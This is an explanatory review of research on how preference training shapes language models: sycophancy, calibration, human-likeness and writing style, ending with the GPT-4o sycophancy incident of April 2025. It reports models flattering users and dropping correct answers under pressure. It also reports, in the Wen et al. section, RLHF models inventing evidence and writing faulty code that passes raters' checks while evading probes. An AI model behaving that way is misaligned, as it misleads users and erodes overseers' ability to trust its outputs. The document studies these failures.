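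Changing an answer after a challenge can be the right response, since the first answer may be wrong. Reconsidering sometimes helped on a set of algebra problems, but overall the assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that such research does not examine how people perceive the replies. A user may take a retraction for flattery, politeness or honest doubt, and counting changed answers does not distinguish between these perceptions.

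### What the human votes favoured

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so their behaviour alone could not show whether feedback was the cause. Sharma and colleagues turned to the votes. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression:

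P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the feature's weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the predicted chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can magnify such small effects. If agreeing replies win 56% of the time and nothing else differs, the reward gap is 0.24. After optimisation at β = 4, a model that started out agreeing in 20% of its replies would agree in 40%.

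This calculation can't be applied directly to false beliefs. The regression estimates the effect of agreement with every other feature held constant, and the same votes also favoured truthfulness. When the user is wrong, a reply that agrees is therefore more likely to be chosen because it agrees, but less likely because it is untrue. The votes could favour agreement in general and still favour correcting most factual mistakes.

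Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test whether the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a misconception above replies that corrected it. They made the agreeing replies as persuasive as they could, using a reward model to pick each one from 4,096 drafts. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction in 95% of cases. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Some of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for detailed replies over brief ones.

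Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so some of the votes for agreement probably came from people who could not tell which reply was right. Collecting more votes from similar people would not fix this.

### The same reward, different directions

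The researchers next used Claude 2's reward model to optimise replies. In best-of-N sampling, they sampled N replies, up to 32, from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As N rose, the selected replies adopted the user's wrong answers less often and repeated the name of the wrong poet less often. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, by contrast, the model became more likely to repeat the wrong name and to adjust its feedback to the user's taste.

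Results on the poem task thus moved in opposite directions under the two procedures, although both used the same reward model. The procedures started from different policies, which may have produced different kinds of agreeing and correcting replies. During reinforcement learning, a habit rewarded on other prompts could also have spread to poems. Sharma and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

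Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining or SFT contributed to it. But if the reward had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, and it did not.

The same reward model selected less sycophantic replies when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful replies and the assistant agrees to give them, though it was still far from ideal. In a harder test, a policy instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the added exchange chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge, which picks a truthful reply whenever one exists, would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because the policy never produced a correction for some misconceptions.

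### Predicting the change from reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps measured in advance predict whether agreement with the user will rise or fall. They took factual questions from the 2023 tests in which the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies, which gave a reward gap between the two sets for each prompt.

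The reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one. If agreement had no effect on the scores, it would score higher on about half of the prompts by chance, so these models favoured correction overall.

To test the prediction, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to replies from a different model, a version of Llama 3 after SFT. As N grew, the selected replies agreed more often on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. The sign of the gap therefore predicted the direction of change for each group, even though the gap was measured on replies that another model wrote under explicit instructions. The experiment does not establish how closely the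 size of a gap predicts the size of a change.

It is also unclear which property of the replies was rewarded. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer, more assertive or longer replies, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. If agreeing replies were warmer in the best-of-N samples too, a reward for warmth would raise agreement there just as a reward for agreement would. A few prompts are also odd tests of accuracy, such as one that asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

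The evidence from actual training is more limited. A public PPO version of the Llama 3 model was more sycophantic than the SFT version. But the researchers did not train it, so the reward used to train it may not have had the gaps they measured. Those gaps also favoured correction on most prompts, so counting prompts would not have predicted an overall increase in sycophancy.

On the remedy, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier test in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. Best-of-N with the adjusted reward produced replies that were less sycophantic. This supports the general idea of penalising agreement, but it does not test the smallest penalty that would prevent an increase in sycophancy.

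### Giving way before preference optimisation

Yao and colleagues found that deferring to a claim in the question and abandoning an answer already given appear at different points in training. They tested 13 checkpoints of open models, from base model to release, and measured the probability they assigned to each option on multiple-choice questions. The models in the main experiments had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

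Suppose a model's own answer is C and the user suggests B. The model's lead is log P(C) − log P(B), and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In an invented example, a base model gives C a probability of 60% and B 20%, so its lead is 1.1 and a push of 1.5 changes its answer. A tuned model gives C 96% and B 2%, so its lead is 3.9 and the same push does not change its answer. The tuned model looks more resistant, although the suggestion reduced both leads by the same amount.

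Something similar happened in the real models. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty, so tuned models switched less often than their base models when the question included the claim, even though the claim influenced them no less. The base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger with a poor record. Post-training left the order unchanged in 196 of 200 cases, which covered ten such comparisons on four datasets with five pairs of base and released models. Much of the influence came from mentioning an answer rather than from deference to a source, since merely stating that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

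The results differed in conversation, when the user objected to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." On most questions, the three base models that could take the test gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative, tuned models switched to it on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same suggestion came before the first answer.

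This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Perez and colleagues measured agreement with a view stated in the prompt, which base models also show. Other studies found that finished assistants changed their answers when challenged, which base models do much less. This difference may not explain every conflict, however. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers under a bare challenge. The format of a challenge may strongly affect base models because they haven't been trained to converse, and one of the base models stopped answering with a letter.

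In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, sycophancy (giving way to the user) appeared before preference optimisation. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased through SFT, DPO and the final stage. For the later OLMo 3, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy emerged during DPO. Replacing DPO with any of six other methods that learn from contrasts between good and bad replies did not help, as sycophancy rates were at least as high. Since DPO had the opposite effect in Tülu 3, the data seem to matter more than the algorithm.

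The training data that makes a model sycophantic is hard to find. The researchers removed up to 60,000 training examples that a probe of the model's internal activations had linked to sycophancy. This had little effect, although the same technique worked well against other behaviours. A model can become more agreeable after training on preference pairs unrelated to agreement, apparently because it picks up the tendency from the model that generated the replies. A developer might therefore find no flattery in the pairs and still end up with a more agreeable model.

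### Why tuned models sometimes resist

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, provide evidence that earlier tuning can protect a model. Consistency training, which needs no human votes, teaches a model to give similar outputs across different samples or wordings, often by training it on selections from its own replies. The researchers first deliberately made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. The models then tended to confirm incorrect answers as well.

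Consistency training raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama 3.1 base models but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. The researchers attribute the tuned models' resistance to RLHF, but their comparison can't isolate its effect because those models had gone through all of post-training, including SFT. The sycophancy was also artificial and limited to one type of arithmetic. The result contradicts a general claim that tuned models are more easily pushed into sycophancy, but it provides little evidence about whether preference optimisation made them agreeable in the first place.

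Two control experiments test selection by reward more directly. Training a model on a single, unselected reply of its own to each prompt left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Training on replies selected by an external reward model increased it. The effect depended on which replies the selection favoured, as the covariance rule would predict.

A reward can also favour independence without anyone labelling the right answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each true-or-false question many times while a user pressed for one answer. Each reply also predicted how the other replies would split. The main part of the reward for an answer was

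log( share of replies giving the answer / share predicted )

where the predicted share is a geometric mean over the replies. Suppose a quarter of the replies contradict the user, but every reply predicted that only 15% would. Contradicting the user earns 0.51 and agreeing earns −0.13. A second part of the reward pays for accurate predictions.

Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure, from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. These results were comparable to those of two methods that train on correct answers, but the training required considerably more computing. Removing the reward for accurate predictions eliminated the benefit.

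The formula depends only on what the model already tends to say, so it can't correct a mistake the model is confident about. A low rate of changed answers may also just mean a larger lead, in Yao and colleagues' terms. The gain in accuracy shows that the model resisted bad suggestions on this test. A separate test would have to check whether it still changes its answer when a user raises a good objection.

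### Confidence in the probabilities

A model that agrees too readily can also be overconfident. Its confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer, which users normally don't see, or the certainty it expresses in writing, with phrases such as "I'm certain" or "I might be wrong". Training can change either without changing the other.

For probabilities, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

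ECE = Σ ( answers in group / all answers ) × | accuracy − average confidence |

If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers and 75 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of post-training making a model's probabilities less accurate. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. The base model's probabilities had almost exactly matched how often its answers were correct. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it does not show how much of the increase came from RLHF.

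The open models suggest that both stages can contribute. Yao and colleagues found that the preferred answer's lead in OLMo 2 grew at every stage of post-training. Across the released models in every family they tested, the typical probability of the chosen answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the models' accuracy. Accuracy had changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets.

The typicality bias described earlier would have this effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and training squares these and rescales them to sum to 100%. The model now gives the first option 84%, but that option is still right only 70% of the time. Calibration can therefore get worse without any answer changing, though no one has shown that this happened to GPT-4.

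Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding agreement is enough to damage calibration. He trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for language that sounded certain. He trained a control model with SFT on 3,000 factual questions with correct answers.

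| Model | ECE on 1,000 questions | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| After neutral SFT | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| After sycophantic training | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The sycophantic model's calibration was slightly worse than that of the control (p = 0.41) and the starting model (p = 0.38), but neither difference was significant. Despite its title, the paper does not demonstrate a collapse. The intervals are wide enough that a small effect remains possible, but an increase in calibration error as large as GPT-4's would probably have been visible.

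Two features of the experiment give reason to expect a weak result. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model, but it corrected the planted answer in two of three prompts in a check before training, and he attributes this resistance to instruction tuning. If the model had already gone through post-training, much of the usual loss of calibration may have happened before the experiment. The training also rewarded certain-sounding wording, while the test measured probabilities.

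Poorly calibrated probabilities can be at least partly corrected. Sahoo used 200 questions with known answers to fit a correction to the model's probabilities. On the remaining 800 questions, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the starting model. The correction requires access to the probabilities and does not change the wording of the replies.

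### Confidence in the words

Stated confidence can be nearly useless as a warning that a model will change its answer when challenged. In the 2023 tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 reported an average confidence of 98.9% in its first answers. When a user challenged those answers, GPT-4 changed about a third of them and again reported 98.9%. Claude 1.3 changed 86% of its answers, yet its stated confidence fell only from 90.6% to 85.3%.

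Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence RLHF-trained models stated when asked was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. A fall in the calibration of the probabilities is therefore not evidence about how confidently a model words its answers, which needs a separate explanation.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached confidence scores to replies and found that reward models rated replies with high scores more favourably, regardless of quality. A policy trained with such a reward model gets more reward for expressing high confidence, even if its answers are no more accurate.

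Two changes to PPO training reduced calibration error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B while keeping performance close to that of ordinary PPO. One retrains the reward model on pairs with confidence scores attached, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other keeps the reward model unchanged and compares each reply's reward with a running average. Replies above the average get a higher reward for stating high confidence, and replies below it get a higher reward for stating low confidence. Because this second method treats the reward as a sign of whether the reply is correct, it inherits any tendency of the reward model to overrate convincing mistakes.

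The preference for certainty may begin with the raters. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the preference data used in post-training was biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Models seldom volunteered uncertainty. When asked to express their confidence, they were wrong in an average of 47% of their confident answers. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not the wording signalled certainty.

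InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility, so they may have had the opposite bias, towards hedging. Both biases are plausible because raters respond to what a developer asks of them. Penalising all hedging and rewarding all hedging are both mistakes, because calibration requires the reward for hedging to depend on how likely the reply is to be right.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

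Raters can reward correctness only if they can recognise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when correct replies are hard to recognise in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train models on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct.

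RLHF led people to approve more of the models' outputs but did not make the outputs correct more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the QuALITY reading questions and 18.3 points on the APPS programming problems. On QuALITY, the trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments for wrong answers. On APPS, they wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people ran, and their code became harder to read.

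Selection alone can raise the acceptance of wrong answers, so the word "mislead" need not mean that the models had learned to deceive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a model's replies are correct and that raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. If approved replies earn a reward of 1 and all others 0, then at β = 1 the ideal policy raises total approval from 55% to 77%, and the share of wrong replies that raters accept from 30% to 54%. Training favours convincing mistakes over obvious ones because raters approve them more often, which is also why it favours correct replies over wrong ones.

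In this example, however, accuracy also rises, from 50% to 61%, because the raters are better than chance. Wen and colleagues found higher approval without higher accuracy, which is more worrying. Making a wrong answer persuasive may have been easier for their models than finding the right one, or the reward may have tracked correctness too poorly for the models to learn it.

The most obvious objection to the set-up is the ten-minute limit, which is short for a long passage or a difficult program. People with more time, a full set of tests or expert help would presumably catch more mistakes. The result therefore applies when the task is too hard for the raters, and isn't a general error rate for RLHF. But developers also pay raters by the hour, and the tasks they want help with keep getting harder. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions without internet access had a similar but smaller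 difficulty.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. These probes can recognise models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, but they did not generalise to models that had become persuasive as a side effect of RLHF. On tasks like these, a developer would need independent evidence of correctness, such as hidden tests for a program, because neither the raters' approval nor these probes would reveal the error.

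## Comparisons of tuned and untuned models with human behaviour

Developers often release a base model together with the assistant they built on it. Researchers can give both models the same task and see which comes closer to what people chose or wrote. This requires no training, so one project can compare dozens of models. But the assistant has been through all of post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation.

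### Predicting what people did in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains everything one participant read and did in a session. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. The participant in the published example pressed E for "bloodshed" and R for "bunkpunk".

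The model reads the transcript up to a response and assigns a probability to what the participant actually did:

score = average of −log P( participant's response | transcript so far )

A lower score means that the model found people's behaviour more predictable. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which is equivalent to giving every response a probability of 21%. (Many responses are words or numbers, which are harder to predict than a choice between two keys.)

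Base models beat their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. Averaged across experiments, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to process images.

These effects are very small by the usual standards, under which a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.11 would mean the two models' scores overlap by 96%, and a random score from the tuned model would be worse than a random score from the base model 53% of the time. Post-training therefore makes the models only slightly less human-like on this measure, though it does so very consistently.

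The gap has grown in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also became better at predicting people over these generations, so the wider gap doesn't imply that the tuned versions became worse.

Tuned models might score badly only because they are overconfident. Suppose 70% of people choose the left option and 30% the right. A model that predicts exactly these shares has an average score of 0.61, where lower is better. A model that gives the left option 95% scores 0.93, although both models give that option the highest probability. If overconfidence were the only change, a tuned model's most probable option would match people's choices as often as before. Binz and colleagues found that it matched less often in experiments with a fixed set of options, so tuning had also changed which options the models gave the highest probability.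 This result does not show how much of the gap in scores is due to overconfidence. Rescaling each model's probabilities before the comparison, as Sahoo did to correct calibration, would help to separate the two effects.

The transcripts are also presented as documents to continue, which suits a base model better than an assistant. But putting the transcripts into each assistant's own chat format made its predictions worse, so the main results use the format in which the tuned models do better.

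The gap appeared in every type of experiment and was largest in reasoning and language tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models absorb the shortcuts and biases of human reasoning from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely changed the accuracy of its predictions (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

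Tuning can also bring a model closer to human behaviour. Centaur was fine-tuned on people's responses from some of the Psych-201 experiments. It then predicted people's responses in experiments outside its training data better than it had before fine-tuning (d = 0.28, standard error 0.10). This gain is larger than any of the average losses from ordinary post-training. The outcome depends on what the training rewards, since Centaur learned to imitate what people did, whereas developers train assistants to give replies that are correct or that raters prefer.

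Tuned models can predict people better than base models when people behave as theory recommends. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on more than 10,000 human decisions. In bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other games with several rounds, the base model won nearly ten times as many comparisons as the tuned model. The tuned models did better on one-shot textbook games, on choices between lotteries and on the first round of the longer games. The researchers attribute this pattern to people returning favours and retaliating as a game goes on, which textbook solutions do not capture.

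The lottery result is hard to reconcile with Psych-201, where tuned models were worse at predicting risky choices too. One possible reason for the difference is that Psych-201 transcripts include each participant's earlier choices, and base models may be better at finding patterns in them. No one has tested this by removing the earlier choices.

### Grammar and rhetoric

Differences in writing style are much larger. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took texts from six genres, including news, fiction, academic writing and film scripts. They gave each model the first 500 words or so and asked for 500 more in the same style and tone. They compared the result with the human author's next 500 words, using a linguist's list of 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. About 8,300 texts had usable continuations from all six models.

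| Feature | GPT-4o's rate relative to people | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, …") | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as the subject of a sentence | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives ("development") | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by "and" or similar words | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

These features make prose dense and heavy with nouns. That suits an academic article but sounds odd in a television script, and the tuned models wrote this way even when the opening was informal. GPT-4o also used the agentless passive, which doesn't name who acted, about half as often as people did.

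OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so the evidence about tuning comes from Llama 3. Its base models used most features at close to human rates, while its tuned versions showed much the same habits as GPT-4o. The 70-billion-parameter versions were generally no closer to human behaviour than the 8-billion-parameter ones.

Even the base models did not write quite like people. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature could tell their texts from human ones only about 75% of the time, but one that also considers combinations of features typically reached 93% to 98% for the six models. The base models may use each feature at a normal rate but combine features in unusual ways.

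### A style that detectors recognise

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured the style without a list of features. They compared how a human, a base model and its tuned version each continued the openings of scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only model continuations within 20% of the human text's length.

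Their first measure is how much of a text already exists, word for word, in a collection of roughly 600 billion tokens, mostly written before 2023:

overlap = ( ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N ) / N

Here ℓᵢ is the length in words of the longest run that starts at word i and appears in the collection, and N is the number of words in the text.

| Type of text | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
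| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |

Tuned models had the lowest overlap for every type of text, but the drop from people to base models was always larger than the drop from base to tuned models. Part of the first drop is artificial, because the collection includes sources of the human texts, so a human text may match a copy of itself. The base models may also have had an advantage over the tuned ones, because they received 75 to 100 tokens of the original text. The tuned models received a description of the text and its first 50 tokens, which gives less help to a model that has memorised the rest.

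The second measure is how often AI-text detectors flag a continuation. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors tested, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. When the researchers gave three pairs of models identical prompts, detection was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the tuned model, so the difference in prompts explains only part of the gap. Developers presumably train detectors mainly on text from finished assistants, so a low rate for base models does not necessarily mean that they write like people.

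Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside the models. As a network processes a token, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points over text that the tuned model wrote, did the same for the base model, and took the direction from the base average to the tuned average. If v is that direction, scaled to length one, they removed it from each point x while the tuned model was writing:

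new x = x − ( x · v ) × v

They found a direction at each layer using 25 openings, and kept the one whose removal lowered Pangram's detection rate most. On 500 new openings, removing it lowered the rate by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of eleven tuned models. Removing random directions, which they tried in four models, lowered the rate by at most 1.6 points. Much of the detection in those seven models therefore depends on the chosen direction. In the final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, removing the chosen direction lowered the rate by only about 6 points.

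Removing the direction also made the writing worse. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language-model judge scored the altered texts about three quarters of a point lower than the tuned model's normal texts for both fluency and relevance, though still higher than the base models' texts. One essay on Chinese values lost its academic tone and its grammar, with phrases such as "that's change". The direction therefore includes some of what makes a tuned model write well. Removing a quarter of it was enough to lower detection sharply, and removing twice the full amount damaged the text most.

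### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Some words have become notorious as signs of AI writing. Reinhart and colleagues found "tapestry" in 23% of GPT-4o's texts, at 155 times the human rate. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could explain such overuse.

The base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it also used 813 of them more often than the human authors did. The overuse in this model therefore came mostly from post-training.

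Next they wrote 30 pairs of abstracts. The two in each pair were similar in content and length, but one contained many more of the overused words. Participants from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit raters, chose the version they preferred. After exclusions, 52.4% of the 4,039 choices were for the version with more of these words.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all choices as independent, even though each participant made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the strong result they report from it compares the 52.4% with zero. Indifference would give 50%, and comparing the same figures with that gives a z of about 1.5, which is not significant.

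The preference would also be a weak explanation. Taken at face value, 52.4% implies a reward gap of about 0.1, and the ideal policy would need a β of about 35 to turn this into the 29-fold rise of "underscore". This is possible, since InstructGPT's best settings corresponded to a β of 50 to 100, but PPO and DPO often fall short of the ideal policy. The gap was also measured for a whole set of words, and would normally be smaller for a single word.

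"Nuanced", the word whose use rose most, does not fit the pattern. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. The researchers noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out. People may also have come to dislike it since assistants made it common, in which case raters at the time of training could have felt differently.

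Llama's post-training included both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward regard feedback as the most plausible cause of overused words because no one had shown that instruction tuning causes them. But example replies that contain "underscore" would teach a model to use the word even without rater preferences. Their experiment suggests that raters may contribute, but comparing the SFT and DPO versions of one model would be a better test.

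### Models released stage by stage

Comparing tuned and untuned models with human behaviour has become easier. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributed slow progress on this question to a lack of open models saved at each stage of training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), however, lists several families with separate versions after SFT and DPO, including OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. OLMo 3 also has versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes these among its 13 checkpoints.

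Anand and colleagues tested which training stage produces the AI-like style in two of these model families. In Tülu 3, removing the direction lowered Pangram's detection rate by an average of 43 percentage points after SFT, 3 points after DPO and 6 points in the final model. They conclude that SFT introduces the most stable part of the style. But these figures measure how well the removal works, which may differ from how much style each stage adds. Pangram flagged 99% of the texts the final Tülu model produced without the removal, so the style was still present, though it may no longer have lain along a single direction. In OLMo 3, removing the direction after SFT raised the detection rate for news articles by 23 points. Detection rates for the unaltered model at each stage would be more informative.

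The training stage responsible is clearer for agreement with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3's DPO stage more than doubled the rate of such agreement in the 7-billion-parameter model, and that the increase persisted through the final stage of reinforcement learning. The DPO data contained two main kinds of pairs. Training only on pairs in which a large model wrote the preferred reply and a small model the rejected one led to more agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT. These comparisons isolate the preference step and part of its data, but they have no human baseline. The work on grounding acts by Shaikh and colleagues also isolates the preference step but includes a human baseline, and it found that models' use of these acts matched people's less closely during preference optimisation.

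Comparing models stage by stage also has problems. A base model needs examples to answer questions reliably, but it may copy their layout. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore prompts base models with the same three examples with and without lists and emphasis. Also, a released version is not always trained directly from the previous one. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven families, notes that the SFT version of SmolLM2 is listed with a parent other than the published base model.

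Open models may also lack the habit that researchers want to explain. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), RLHF is probably the main reason why models overuse the figure of speech "not X but Y", but the paper describes this as an inference, since it compares people only with tuned models. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin version of the figure in replies to 1,061 prompts. People used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. The paper also tested twelve open checkpoints from five model families at different training stages, and ten of them used it less than 0.5 times. Studying DPO in OLMo 2 or Tülu 3 therefore can't explain the habit, because these models barely have it. Checkpoints from the commercial models' training stages could help explain it, but the developers have not released them.

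### When resembling people matters

A model that simulates people should make the same mistakes they do. Binz and colleagues mention simulating patients to train psychiatrists, simulating students to test a curriculum, and forecasting how the public will respond to a policy. Most earlier simulations used tuned models because they are easier to prompt. The results from Psych-201 favour base models, or models trained on human responses, such as Centaur, while those from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart suggest that a tuned model may be better for a single decision without any history. Checking a simulation against real people in the same task is likely to matter more than choosing between a base and a tuned model, because the average differences on Psych-201 are so small.

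Most requests to an assistant do not require it to predict what people would do. Someone who asks whether "warzone" is an English word wants the right answer, even when a tired participant would press the wrong key. A lower score on the reasoning experiments in Psych-201 may even be a sign that post-training has worked.

Writing falls between these cases. A dense, noun-heavy summary may serve its reader well, but someone who asks for light edits to a personal essay usually wants to keep their own voice. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when making minimal edits, while people who revised essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Readers, however, may want the style to be recognisable. Anand and colleagues warn that their method could help people pass off machine-written text as human.

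## Reports and logs from deployed assistants

Outsiders don't have checkpoints of the commercial models, so to learn how a popular assistant acquired a habit, they have to rely on what the company publishes and on logs of real conversations. These sources cover far more users than any laboratory study, but they rarely include a comparison in which only one thing changed. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two unwanted habits in ChatGPT, flattering users and mentioning goblins.

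### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

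OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its later, fuller account that each change had looked beneficial individually. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

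Changes to a reward that look harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary reward scores flattering replies 0.3 lower than others, and two new signals each score them 0.5 higher. If developers add only one of the signals, with a quarter of the total weight, flattering replies still score 0.1 lower overall and training discourages flattery. If they add both, with a quarter of the weight each, flattering replies score 0.1 higher and training encourages flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights or the results of training without the thumbs signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

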